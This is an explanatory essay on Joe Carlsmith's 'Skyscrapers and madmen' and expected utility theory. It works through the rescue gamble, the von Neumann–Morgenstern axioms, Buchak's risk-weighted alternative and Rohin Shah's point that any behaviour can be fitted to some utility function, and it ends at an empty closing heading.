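# Joe Carlsmith's essay "Skyscrapers and madmen" on maximizing expected utility

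## One life for certain, or a 1% chance of saving a thousand

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published "Skyscrapers and madmen", an essay in decision theory, on his blog on 16 March 2022. It is about expected utility maximization, a rule for choosing between options whose results are uncertain. The rule is to multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, add these up for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. The essay offers a way to picture the rule and answers some objections, including that even a madman who twitches at random could count as maximizing expected utility. It is the first of four essays collected as *On expected utility* (2022). The second defends choosing options that will probably fail, the third explains theorems that assume probabilities are given, and the fourth covers theorems meant to justify the probabilities as well. Carlsmith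 has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford and worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy when he wrote the series. In November 2025 he moved to the AI company Anthropic, a decision he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He works on the values of Anthropic's model, Claude, and was a lead author of *Claude's Constitution* (2026).

Carlsmith had a personal reason for writing the essay. He thought it could be worth spending a whole career on preventing a catastrophe that was unlikely to happen anyway, and his favorite defence of such choices rests on theorems. He had mostly seen these theorems presented as a list of axioms and a conclusion, without the proof, and he was unsure how many enthusiasts had read the proofs. He also worried about bullying himself, because it was easy to reduce the theorems to the idea that "apparently the scary math I'll never understand"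 required this of him, and that he was silly and bad if he refused. He did not think that was a healthy basis for choices that might take years of his work and achieve nothing.

### The rule and the picture

An expected utility maximizer does three things. She assigns a probability to each possible outcome of each action open to her. She assigns each outcome a real number, its utility, which stands for something like how much she prefers it. Then she picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum, over the action's possible outcomes, of probability times utility. In symbols, for an action a with possible outcomes o,

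EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(o) × U(o),

where Pₐ(o) is the probability of o if she does a. Hardly anyone thinks people should work this out for every decision. The usual claim is that an ideally rational person chooses as if she had.

In Carlsmith's running example, option A saves one life for certain, while option B has a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives and otherwise saves no one. If each life counts the same, saving a thousand is a thousand times better than saving one. The expected utility of A is then 1 × 1 = 1, and that of B is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10. Someone maximizing expected utility therefore chooses B, even though it has a 99% chance of saving no one.

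*Expected Utility Maximization*, Carlsmith and Balasubramanian's 2024 adaptation of the first two essays for utilitarianism.net, turns the options into charities. One pays for an intensive treatment that saves a single patient. The other spends the same money on giving a thousand people an old oral medicine, which scientists estimate has a 1% chance of working on the new strain. It would work for all of them or none, so this option still saves either a thousand lives or none.

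The skyscrapers in the essay's title illustrate this calculation. Carlsmith pictures each action as a city on a one-by-one square of ground, where area represents probability. The square is divided into plots, one for each possible outcome, and each plot has a building whose height is the utility of that outcome. The expected utility of the action is the total volume of its buildings. Option A is a one-storey building that covers the whole square. Option B is a thousand-storey tower on one hundredth of the square, with the rest left empty. The tower has ten times the volume of the low building. Carlsmith sometimes uses a two-dimensional version, with probability on the horizontal axis and utility on the vertical axis, in which expected utility is an area.

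The picture also shows that changing the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes can let one city overtake another, but multiplying every utility by the same positive number or adding the same amount to each cannot. Multiplying stretches every building by the same factor, and adding gives every building in every city the same number of extra storeys.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker thinks rain is 60% likely and must decide whether to bring an umbrella. She gives utility 10 to staying dry with her hands free, 5 to staying dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and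 leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she leaves it.

So the choice depends on how much taller the second building is, not just on whether a thousand lives are better than one. Carlsmith sets its height at a thousand storeys by assuming that each life counts the same.

Carlsmith and Balasubramanian suggest that many people still lean towards A because the top of B's tower is in the clouds. They mean that people are bad at comparing large numbers of sufferers, and so underrate B. This may be why people prefer A, but it shows that they are mistaken only if saving a thousand lives really is a thousand times as good as saving one. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian concede in a footnote to the adaptation that claims about adding up lives go beyond expected utility maximization, which is neutral about what has value.

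### Value and utility

Value and utility are easy to conflate here. Value is how good an outcome is. Utility, as most decision theorists now use the word, is a number that represents an agent's preferences, including her preferences between gambles. The classical utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, and this older sense still causes confusion.

Utility need not rise in proportion to the amount of a good thing. Daniel Bernoulli illustrated this in 1738 with an example about money, retold by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a lottery ticket gives a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of nothing. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average, but paying 9,000 for it makes sense only for a rich man, not for a pauper. Each further ducat adds less utility than the one before, so the pauper has a great deal to lose by giving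 up his first 9,000.

The same can hold for lives saved. If saving no one has a utility of 0, option A's expected utility is the utility of saving one life, and option B's is a hundredth of the utility of saving a thousand. B is therefore better only if saving a thousand lives has more than 100 times the utility of saving one. At exactly 100 times, the two options tie. Here is how they compare under four ways that utility could rise with the number of lives saved, n.

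| Utility of saving n lives | Utility of 1,000 lives (one life = 1) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| n to the power 2/3 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| square root of n | 31.6 | 1 | 0.32 |
| base-2 logarithm of (1 + n) | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |

Someone whose utility is the square root of the number of lives saved maximizes expected utility by choosing A, the one certain life, and breaks no rule of the theory. She would prefer a 1% gamble only if it could save more than 10,000 lives.

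This makes one of Carlsmith's remarks too strong. Towards the end of the essay he imagines choosing A and then claiming to be a maximizer after all, because "I just value one life saved more than a thousand". He means this excuse to be absurd, but nobody who chooses A needs it, because they only have to value saving a thousand lives at less than a hundred times saving one. The square-root chooser values it at nearly 32 times as much, and would save the thousand if she could have either for certain. A reader made much the same objection in the comments on the LessWrong copy, Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 1* (2022), pointing out that a chooser can put a high value on the first life saved and a lower value on numbers 2 to 1,000.

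The weaker excuse looks bad if the square root is supposed to describe how much lives matter. The second life adds 0.41 to the total and the thousandth adds about 0.016, roughly a sixtieth of what the first added. The thousandth person could fairly ask why their life adds so little. Another commenter on the LessWrong copy said the explanations that came to mind for such a curve were "not entirely flattering", and a further comment attributed the curve to insensitivity to scale when the lives are distant strangers'.

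A more respectable way to hold the same preferences is to believe that every life matters equally, and that a thousand lives are exactly a thousand times as good as one, but to be cautious about gambling with them. Such a person's utility rises less than proportionally with the number of lives saved because she is averse to risk, not because she discounts the thousandth person. Carlsmith leaves little room for this view. In the second essay he writes that to choose Y on the toss of a coin over X for certain "just is to decide" that Y is at least twice as valuable. By that standard, a woman who chooses one sure rescue over a coin toss for three has decided that three lives are worth less than twice as much as one. She would deny this and say she simply didn't want to risk saving nobody. If value and utility are different things, that is a good answer. An argument that she should choose B would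 have to show that her utility should be proportional to the number of lives saved, which doesn't follow from the definition of expected utility.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Perhaps the theorems supply it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best known one in 1944, and it is the first that Carlsmith works through in the third essay. It takes probabilities as given and starts only from a person's preferences between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each.

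Carlsmith sets the scene in heaven. God is deciding which world to create from a finite menu, has a wheel that can produce any probability, and asks someone to choose between lotteries over worlds. The chooser stands outside all of the worlds. Nervousness before the spin or regret after it can therefore matter only as part of the worlds on offer. Her preferences have to meet four conditions, for all lotteries A, B and C (the letters here stand for any lotteries at all, not for the two rescues):

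- Completeness: she prefers A to B, or prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Independence: she prefers A to B if and only if she prefers a mixture of A and C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture of A and C is worse than B.

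The theorem is that her preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function represents them. A function represents her preferences if she always prefers the lottery with the higher utility and each lottery's utility is the expected utility of its outcomes. The function is unique, except that all the skyscrapers can be stretched by the same factor or raised by the same amount without changing the order of the cities.

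All of the conditions can be disputed. Carlsmith defends Completeness by supposing that if the chooser refuses to compare two lotteries, God tosses them to his dog Fido and picks the one that Fido drools on more. Carlsmith asks why the chooser would leave the decision to the dog. That is a good reason to make a choice, but perhaps not a reason to have a preference. *Decision Theory*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, points out that Completeness holds automatically if preferences are just dispositions to choose, since some choice must happen, but is open to doubt if they are judgements about which option is better. Carlsmith's main argument for Transitivity is that someone whose preferences run in a circle will pay, trade by trade, to end up where she started.

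The proof relies mainly on Independence, which implies that someone who prefers a world of puppies to a world of mud should also prefer a 40% chance of puppies to a 40% chance of mud when the remaining 60% is a world of flowers in both cases. The chance of flowers is the same either way, so her feelings about flowers are irrelevant to the choice. Carlsmith grants that real people often violate Independence but doesn't see this as much of an objection to it as an ideal. Continuity implies that a person should accept some tiny risk of death to get from a mediocre restaurant to a good one. This sounds odd at first, but he answers that the probability can be as small as one likes, far smaller than the risk of walking a few blocks to the better place. He admits that Continuity can fail for someone who puts infinite value on an outcome such as heaven.

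The proof depends on a way of measuring utility. Because the menu is finite, it has a best world and a worst one. The best has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, so no utility exceeds 1, which matters once the prizes become enormous. The utility of any world in between is the probability p at which the chooser is indifferent between having that world for certain and taking a gamble with chance p of the best world and chance 1 − p of the worst. Continuity guarantees that such a p exists. Abram Demski's summary of the theorem on the Alignment Forum includes this indifference point in the continuity condition itself.

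In Carlsmith's example, the chooser prefers puppies to frogs, frogs to flowers, and flowers to mud. Puppies have a utility of 1 and mud has a utility of 0. She is indifferent between frogs and an 80% chance of puppies with mud otherwise, so frogs have a utility of 0.8. She is indifferent between flowers and a 10% chance of puppies with mud otherwise, so flowers have a utility of 0.1.

Suppose she is then offered a lottery with a 30% chance of frogs and a 70% chance of flowers. She is indifferent between frogs and an 80% chance of puppies (with mud otherwise), so by Independence she can replace frogs with that gamble without making the lottery better or worse. She can likewise replace flowers with a 10% chance of puppies, which leaves only puppies and mud as prizes. The chance of puppies is now 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, so the original lottery's utility is 0.31, which is also its expected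 utility. Any lottery over the available prizes can be reduced in this way to a single chance of puppies, and she must prefer a higher chance to a lower one. For example, if one lottery gives a 90% chance of puppies and another gives 50%, they can be arranged on a wheel so that both give puppies on 50% of it and mud on 10%. On the remaining 40%, the first gives puppies and the second gives mud.

The same method applies to the rescues. Saving a thousand lives is the best outcome, with utility 1, and saving none is the worst, with utility 0. The utility of saving one life is the probability at which the chooser is indifferent between one sure rescue and a gamble on saving the thousand. Option B is that gamble at 1%, so she prefers A if her utility for one life is above 0.01 and B if it is below. The theorem doesn't settle which she should prefer, because it derives her utilities from her preferences.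 Someone who counts every life equally has a utility of 0.001 for one life and chooses B, while the square-root chooser has a utility of about 0.032 and chooses A. Both choices are consistent with the theorem. Carlsmith accepts this in the second essay, where he writes that expected utility maximization makes a person's choices consistent and leaves it to her to decide what is worth what.

Consistency still rules out some combinations of choices. Suppose someone takes A over B because A is certain. Then she faces a 1-in-100 chance of saving one life and a 1-in-10,000 chance of saving a thousand, and she chooses the second because neither is at all likely to succeed. Each choice is easy to sympathise with, but together they violate Independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with the same 99% chance of saving no one mixed into each. No utilities fit both choices, because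 the first requires one life to have more than a hundredth of the utility of a thousand, and the second requires it to have less.

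## A gamble that is taken only once

Someone who counts every life equally may accept that option B has ten times the expected utility of option A and still hesitate, because B will almost certainly save nobody. Carlsmith says it isn't good enough to reassure her with what he calls the "quick argument" for maximizing expected utility, a common argument that B does better in the long run. If she chose B repeatedly, with a fresh 1% chance each time, she would almost certainly save about ten times as many people as by always choosing A.

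The argument relies on the law of large numbers. Over many independent trials, the share of successes gets close to the probability of success. When that probability is 1%, this takes many rounds. B needs 69 rounds before it is more likely than not to have saved anyone, and about 300 before that chance reaches 95%. After 1,000 rounds, A has saved 1,000 people, and the probability that B has saved more is above 99.9%.

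The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that the argument extends beyond identical rounds to a series of quite different decisions, as long as they are independent and the probabilities and utilities aren't too extreme. This version applies more widely than Carlsmith's, since most people take many unrelated gambles in a lifetime, but it still fails in the cases he cares about.

### When repetition doesn't help

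Suppose B saves the thousand people only if seven particular consecutive digits of pi are all odd. For someone who doesn't know the digits, the chance is 1 in 128, or about 0.8%. But the digits never change. If any of them is even, B fails every time, and someone who never learns the results could keep choosing it forever without saving anyone.

Or suppose that choosing between A and B is the only thing she will ever do. Defenders of expected utility maximization still say she should choose B, and they can't explain why by pointing to averages. Choosing a career is close to this. People change careers only a few times, and someone working to prevent an unlikely catastrophe may never find out whether the work mattered.

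One could try to rescue the argument by counting other people's choices. If everyone who shares her values takes long shots, the gamble is repeated even though each person takes it only once. Carlsmith has four replies. First, defenders of the rule would recommend B even if nobody else ever faced such a choice. Second, some people have aims that no one else shares. Bob, for example, wants Bob to eat as many corn fritters as possible. Third, if the argument appeals to a joint effort, it is unclear what she should do when she knows that the others won't do their part. Fourth, failures can be correlated across people. If there is a 5% chance that an asteroid is heading for Earth, and every expected utility maximizer joins the effort to stop it, there is still a 95% chance that all their work is unnecessary.

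The asteroid is the most damaging of these for a career like the one Carlsmith has in mind. Thousands of careers can depend on the same fact about the world, just as a million choices of B can depend on the same seven digits.

Two commenters on the LessWrong copy, *On expected utility, part 1*, pointed out that the argument also assumes that utilities add up across rounds. The square-root chooser could apply the square root to each round or to her lifetime total, and her attitude to a single round would be the same. If she takes the square root of the number saved in each round and adds these up, a thousand rounds of A give her a utility of 1,000, while a thousand rounds of B, with about ten successes, give her about 316. She then maximizes her long-run utility by choosing A, although this saves some 9,000 fewer people. If she takes the square root of the total number saved over her lifetime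 instead, A gives her 31.6 and B gives her about 100, so she should choose B.

Adding up also fails when each round affects the next. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an investor can back start-ups that each have a 20% chance of paying back tenfold and otherwise lose everything. On average she doubles her stake. If she puts in all her money every time, she is almost certain to be bankrupt after ten rounds. If she instead invests a fresh £100,000 each year and never reinvests her returns, she has an 89% chance of having at least as much after ten years as if she had left the money in the bank at no interest.

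A LessWrong commenter raised the Kelly criterion, a rule for repeated bets in which the gambler maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth at each step. Under this rule, she would stake about a ninth of her money on each of these start-ups. The commenter argued that the logarithm comes from the way the bets compound, not from how much she values money, beyond her wanting more of it. So even where the long-run argument works, it may support maximizing something other than her own expected utility.

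### Three arguments for the long shot

Carlsmith's second essay offers three arguments that apply to a single choice, all of which take the 1% as given. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy, *On expected utility, part 2*, said that the example felt like an emergency, and that in a real emergency saving the one might well be right, because nobody could be sure that the chance was really 1%. The reader thought B was clearly the right choice if there was time to become sure of the figure. Carlsmith agrees that such hesitation can be sensible in practice, for instance when more information might change the estimate a lot.

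Carlsmith expects that most people would choose a coin flip that saves five lives on heads over saving one life for certain. He expects they would also choose a flip that saves fifteen on heads over saving five for certain. Someone who takes the first flip and gets heads could then be offered the second, just before the five are saved. If she would accept, she has in effect chosen a 25% chance of saving fifteen lives over saving one for certain.

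A longer chain leads to B. Suppose she is always indifferent between saving some number of people and flipping a coin to save twice as many or no one. Seven such steps make her indifferent between saving one person for certain and a 1 in 128 chance of saving 128. B is better than that gamble because it has a higher chance of saving more people, so she should prefer B to A.

This depends on how many times more lives she demands each time a flip halves the odds. Carlsmith says that she can demand more than double, as long as she doesn't demand too much more. Seven flips multiply the lives by this factor to the seventh power. That result must not exceed 1,000, so the factor can be at most about 2.7. The square-root chooser demands a factor of 4, so after seven flips she wants 16,384 lives, and the chain gives her no reason to choose B.

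A person can even accept both of Carlsmith's opening gambles and consistently choose A. If she demands 2.9 times as many lives per flip, she will flip for five instead of one and for fifteen instead of five, but after seven flips her price is about 1,725 lives. The chain is persuasive for people who already think that two lives are worth nearly twice as much as one, even when they are gambling. Carlsmith more or less says so himself: the flips remind her how much more she values the bigger prize. (Where the chain leads if it never stops is another matter.)

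His next argument starts with an urn of 100 numbered balls. B saves all thousand people, including Bob, if ball 1 comes up. Ball 2 is equally likely, so it makes no difference to Bob if Carlsmith moves him there. Carlsmith then moves Sally to ball 3, John to ball 4, and so on until each ball saves ten people. B now saves ten people for certain, which is clearly better than saving one.

Bob's chance of surviving stays the same throughout, but moving him to ball 2 doubles the chance that somebody survives, from 1% to 2%. Someone who dreads saving nobody would consider that an improvement, and by the end the improvements are large. The square-root chooser values saving ten people for certain ten times as highly as B. She can agree that saving ten for certain is better than saving one for certain, and still rank B below both.

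The urn argument therefore needs each life to count separately from the others. In the third essay, Carlsmith calls this kind of condition separability and, following the philosopher John Broome, sketches a theorem about it. The theorem concerns good or bad things that can happen at several locations. If the ranking of what happens at any group of locations never depends on what happens at the rest, and a continuity condition holds, then overall outcomes can be ranked by giving a number to what happens at each location and adding the numbers up.

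The proof uses one improvement at one location as its unit. Another improvement is worth one unit if it exactly makes up for losing the first. Since this exchange rate doesn't depend on what happens at the other locations, we can move units between locations without changing how good the whole is. For example, utilities of 1, 5 and 9 at three locations are as good as 9, 4 and 2, which is better than 3, 4 and 2 because it is higher at the first location and equal at the others.

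In the urn, each pairing of a person with a ball is a location. If all these locations are separable, and all the people and balls count equally, then the better option is the one that saves more lives in expectation. That is a reasonable view about lives, but it already contains the conclusion that B is better. Carlsmith concedes that lives are the easy case for his method, because they come in units whose values are plausibly independent.

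The last argument is based on what the people in danger want. A thousand people are drowning. Option A saves one of them at random, which gives each a 0.1% chance of living, while option B gives each a 1% chance. They all want B. Carlsmith asks what a rescuer who chooses A is doing, and why she calls it helping people. He suspects that she wants to be someone who saved a life, even though her choice makes everyone ten times less likely to live.

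I find no way for the square-root chooser to shrug this off.

She would be overruling a thousand people about their own chances of survival. But they agree only because nobody knows whom A would save. If they knew it would save Alice, she would want A and the other 999 would want B. Some philosophers think that this matters morally. Carlsmith doesn't, and points out that if it did, everyone in the water should pay a lot to stop the rescuer from finding out the name. That would be odd, since knowing the name doesn't change how many people live. Still, once the name is known, Alice has a complaint against B that nobody had before, and appealing to what everyone wants no longer answers it.

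### Buchak's rival theory

The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects the assumption that an outcome's weight must equal its probability. In Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2015), a reply to two critics, she defends her theory of risk-weighted expected utility. It adds a third ingredient to probabilities and utilities, a risk function r, which describes how much a person cares about what happens in the better cases compared with the worse ones. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one,

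REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when there are more outcomes, she starts with the utility of the worst one and adds each step up in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility.

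Buchak imagines an agent called Rhoda, who squares probabilities. Suppose Rhoda values a thousand lives at a thousand times one life. A scores 1. B's probability of 0.01 becomes a weight of 0.0001, which multiplied by a thousand lives gives a score of 0.1. She chooses A even though she values every life equally. In effect, she values a gamble at what she would get on average if she ran it twice and had to keep the worse result.

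Rhoda and the square-root chooser agree about every choice between one certain life and some chance of saving more. But if both also count another 10,000 people who will survive whatever happens, the square-root chooser switches to B, because the next thousand lives now add value almost in proportion to their number. Rhoda still chooses A because she is cautious about the gamble itself, a position that Carlsmith's treatment of value and utility leaves little room for.

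Her caution violates Independence, because adding the same prize to two tickets can reverse her choice between them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version of a famous example by Maurice Allais, in which an urn holds 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. One ticket pays £1,000 on green or blue, and another pays £1,200 on green only. If Rhoda's utility is proportional to money, the tickets score 40 and 43.3, so she takes the second. If both tickets also pay £1,000 on red, the first guarantees £1,000 and scores 1,000, while the second scores 987, so she takes the first.

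Carlsmith objects that people who violate Independence will pay to switch gambles and then pay to switch back. His example is someone who prefers saving five lives if one coin lands heads to saving fifteen if two coins both land heads, but who, once the first coin had landed heads, would flip again for fifteen rather than keep the five. She pays a dollar to swap the two-flip ticket for the one-flip ticket. If the first coin lands heads, she pays another dollar to swap back.

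Rhoda avoids this trap because she turns down the second flip both before and after the first, but she can fall into one with the urn. Suppose she holds the ticket she values at £987 and pays £5 to swap it for the sure £1,000. Someone then looks at the ball and tells her it isn't red. Her old ticket now has a 95% chance of paying £1,200, which she values at £1,083, so she pays £5 to get it back. She has spent £10 and holds the same ticket she started with. If the ball had been red, she would have spent £5 to get the same £1,000 her old ticket would have paid.

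Buchak agrees that this would be irrational but says the fault is in how Rhoda plans. Only a naive chooser, who ignores what she will do later, pays twice. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she would switch back, so she keeps her original ticket. A resolute chooser pays once for the sure £1,000 and sticks with it.

One of the critics, Rachael Briggs, objects that sophisticated choice has its own drawback. A sophisticated Rhoda will sometimes refuse free information that comes with a small gift, because she knows the information would change her mind. She would have done better, however things turned out, by taking the gift and keeping to her original choice. Buchak answers that Rhoda never had this combination available at any one time. Sophisticated choice suits a view of agency on which Rhoda today and Rhoda tomorrow are like two people who each do their best and end up with a result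 that both like less than an alternative. Buchak says that anyone who thinks of a person as a single agent over time should be resolute instead. She admits that she can't combine sophisticated choice with the view that rationality applies to a person over time.

This defence seems fair, but it requires Rhoda either to give up a plan she prefers or to refuse a later swap that she would then like to make. An expected utility maximizer faces neither problem. Still, the trap doesn't show that Rhoda is bound to lose money, so it doesn't force her to choose B.

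Briggs also points out that for Rhoda, part of a gamble has no fixed value of its own, which makes complicated decisions harder to simplify. Buchak largely accepts this, and says that the value of a part depends on the whole gamble it belongs to. Rhoda would answer the urn argument for B in the same way, by saying that how much it helps to move Bob to ball 2 depends on what the other balls do.

The long run matters to Buchak's theory too. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that if rational people judge whole courses of action, as many philosophers assume, the theory recommends nearly the same choices as expected utility maximization. For example, if Rhoda judges a series of independent rounds as a package, twelve rounds are enough for her to choose B every time, since she values twelve rounds of B at about 12.9 lives and twelve rounds of A at 12. Wilkinson (2021), in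 *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, argues that such long-run arguments don't defeat theories that allow for risk aversion. Either way, the arguments have least force when a choice is made only once, or when any number of choices depend on the same digits of pi, and in those cases Rhoda still chooses A.

Rhoda might still join the asteroid effort. Suppose an impact is the worst possible outcome, with a utility of 0, and survival has a utility of 1. Cutting the risk from 5% to 4% raises expected utility by 0.01. For Rhoda the gain is 0.96² − 0.95², or about 0.019, nearly twice as much, because she gives extra weight to the worst case. Her objection to B therefore doesn't apply to every career that will probably not matter.

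It is also doubtful whether she should apply her own caution to other people's lives. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that when a gamble affects the welfare of others, the chooser should set risk aversion aside and maximize expected welfare. Carlsmith's example of the drowning people supports this. Each of them will either live or die, so even if they all weighed risks as Rhoda does, they would all prefer a 1% chance of living to a 0.1% chance. Buchak (2026), in the abstract of a conference talk, treats choosing for others as a separate problem, closely tied to how benefits should be shared among people. Of Carlsmith's three arguments, the one about the drowning people is the strongest against Rhoda, as long as nobody knows whom A would save.

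Carlsmith's own reason for preferring B is that saving a thousand lives is important enough to be worth the risk. He also says that someone who takes a long shot should keep trying to win and to improve her chances, and that if she fails, she shouldn't console herself that it was never likely to work. She may have chosen reasonably, but a thousand people are dead, and she could have saved one of them.

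## Can a rock or a twitching madman be said to maximize utility?

An ideally rational agent only has to choose as if she had calculated expected utilities. She does this if her preferences are representable, meaning that some set of probabilities and some utility function make each of her choices the option with the highest expected utility. This weak requirement makes the theory easier to accept, since few people think in numbers, but it also raises the suspicion that anything could meet it, including a rock.

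### The garden and the deer

In the second essay, Carlsmith imagines someone who has grown a beautiful garden and plans to go for a walk this afternoon. She hears at the village pub, not the most reliable source, that a family of deer is eating people's gardens. She will lose hers if they come while she is out, but she can shoo them away if she stays home.

Suppose she would give up ten walks to save the garden from certain destruction, and each walk is worth the same to her whatever happens to the garden. Let a walk with the garden intact have a utility of 1, and a walk with the garden ruined a utility of 0. Staying at home with the garden intact then has a utility of 0.9, because missing one walk is a tenth as bad for her as losing the garden. If p is the probability that the deer come, walking has an expected utility of 1 − p and staying has 0.9, so walking is better only if p is below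 10%.

Even if she thinks there is no way to estimate the chance of deer, she still has to go or stay. If she wants her choices to fit expected utility maximization, going for the walk means treating the chance as less than 10%. If she instead accepts that the chance is 1% but thinks gardens and walks are too different to compare, going means treating the garden as worth fewer than 100 walks.

If she refuses to name either number, her choice fits many pairs of numbers. Staying is better whenever the probability of deer times the garden's value in walks is more than 1. So if she stays, she might think the chance is 1% and the garden is worth 150 walks, or that the chance is 10% and the garden is worth 15.

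Her other choices can show whether she thinks the chance of deer is 1% and values the garden at 150 walks, or thinks the chance is 10% and values it at 15. Suppose she can win a million dollars by betting either that the deer will come or that ball 1 will be drawn from an urn of 20, a 5% chance. She should bet on the ball if she thinks the chance of deer is 1%, and on the deer if she thinks it is 10%. Or suppose she can see the deer coming and must give up 20 walks to save the garden. She should do so if the garden is worth 150 walks to her, but not if it is worth 15. Carlsmith concludes that people are always putting weights on outcomes and possibilities, whether or not they admit it.

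### The rock, the madman and the fruit trader

If one afternoon at home fits so many combinations of probabilities and utilities, perhaps any behaviour fits at least one. A rock does exactly what it would do if sitting still gave it the most utility. A madman who twitches at random also maximizes utility if we assign 1 to twitching in exactly this way in exactly this situation, and 0 to everything else.

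A trader pays a dollar to swap his apple for an orange, another to swap the orange for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. He has paid three dollars to end up with the apple he began with. His preferences may still satisfy Transitivity, which forbids circular preferences. Perhaps he prefers oranges to apples at the time of the first swap, pears to oranges at the second, and apples to pears at the third. These preferences aren't circular, because an apple now and an apple later are different things. If each swap is worth two dollars to him when he makes it, he gains more from each one than he pays.

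Carlsmith takes the madman from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, whose own examples, listed in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter "A". Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), gives a recipe that covers them all. Take any policy, meaning a rule that fixes what an agent will do after every possible history of the universe. For a history h and an action a, let

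U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores the maximum of 1 at every step, and any other behaviour would score less. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez extends this to every object in the universe, since each perfectly maximizes a function that gives 1 to whatever consequences its behaviour actually has.

Shah asks whether this leaves the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with no content. He answers that the recipe assumes a world without chance, whereas most of the theorem's conditions are about lotteries. Without lotteries, only Transitivity matters, and an observer who sees one history occur can always rank it first.

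### Having preferences and having representable ones

Carlsmith replies that appealing to these examples conflates two questions. The first is whether a physical system has preferences, and how anyone could tell what they are, which he considers hard and sets aside. The second is whether a utility function can represent every possible set of preferences, and it plainly can't. If someone prefers puppies to flowers, flowers to mud, and mud to puppies, the number for puppies would have to be higher than itself.

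Random preferences are very unlikely to fit a utility function. With three options and no ties, there are eight ways to settle the three pairwise comparisons, of which six are rankings and two are circles. With ten options, there are 45 comparisons and about 35 trillion ways to settle them, but only 3.6 million of these are rankings. A madman who tossed a coin for each comparison would therefore have about a one in ten million chance of ending up with preferences that any utility function could represent, even before considering his preferences over lotteries.

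The theorems assume a chooser who has preferences. In Carlsmith's view a rock has none, so there is nothing for a utility function to represent. To test the madman, Carlsmith imagines God taking him outside the world and showing him two buttons. Button A creates a world in which he twitches exactly as he does now, and button B creates one in which he is sane and healthy. If he valued his twitching above everything, he would press A every time. Carlsmith expects him to twitch until he hits one of the buttons by accident.

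Pressing A every time wouldn't be enough to show a preference, because a rock that God balanced on button A would press it too. Swapping what the buttons do would help tell the two cases apart. Someone who wanted the twitching world would then press the other button, while the rock would stay on A.

A defender of Shah's recipe could insist that the madman's utility function covers twitching in front of buttons, but the function would then need a new clause for each new movement and would never predict one in advance. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot programmed to find anything that looks blue and shoot it with a laser, and compares giving it an elaborate utility function to overfitting a curve. Fernandez suggests that when it is a good idea to model something as an expected utility maximizer, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever is doing the modelling. The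 gardener meets this standard. Her bet on the urn helps predict whether she will stay at home the next time there is a rumour of deer, while nothing comparable helps predict the madman's next twitch.

This is a sensible way to tell the gardener from the madman, but it makes having preferences a matter of degree and partly dependent on the observer. Carlsmith doesn't adopt it or offer an alternative. Shah writes in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* that it isn't clear how to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from other behaviour.

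### When a redescription is only an excuse

The fruit trader is a harder case than the madman, because he clearly has preferences, and fine distinctions between outcomes are sometimes fair. In the third essay, Carlsmith discusses a traveller who prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. He prefers Rome to mountaineering because Rome is cultured, and staying at home to Rome because he doesn't like holidays and would rather watch television. These preferences look circular too. But staying at home is cowardly only if he could have gone mountaineering, so he can fairly treat staying at home instead of mountaineering as a different outcome from staying at home instead of visiting Rome. Carlsmith allows for this by having people choose between whole worlds.

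The trader can use the same device to separate apples at one time from apples at another. But the traveller minds being a coward, whereas the trader probably doesn't care when he holds an apple. Carlsmith says that someone else might have made those three trades rationally, but not someone whose feelings about fruit stay the same.

If the trader doesn't like it when fruit changes hands, claiming that he does won't help him. Nobody can prove him irrational, but he is still three dollars poorer. Someone who chooses to save one life for certain over the long shot, and then makes up a utility function to fit, is in the same position. Carlsmith writes that "This was supposed to be about lives, or fruit", so he isn't interested in escaping the word "irrational".

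That is a good answer for people examining their own choices, and he wrote the essay for them. But it seems to conflict with his remark in the second essay that choosing a gamble is deciding what the prize is worth. If choices settle what a person values, it is hard to see how a utility function that fits her choices could get her values wrong. He avoids this problem by also counting how she would choose in situations she may never face, so the trader's three swaps have to fit with everything else he would do with fruit. But Carlsmith admits that if a person's choices as a whole fit no utility function, it becomes harder to say which probabilities and utilities are hers. Most people's choices probably don't fit one. Someone has to work out what a real person's preferences are to find out whether they are representable, and Carlsmith set that question aside.

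### A pencil in the eye

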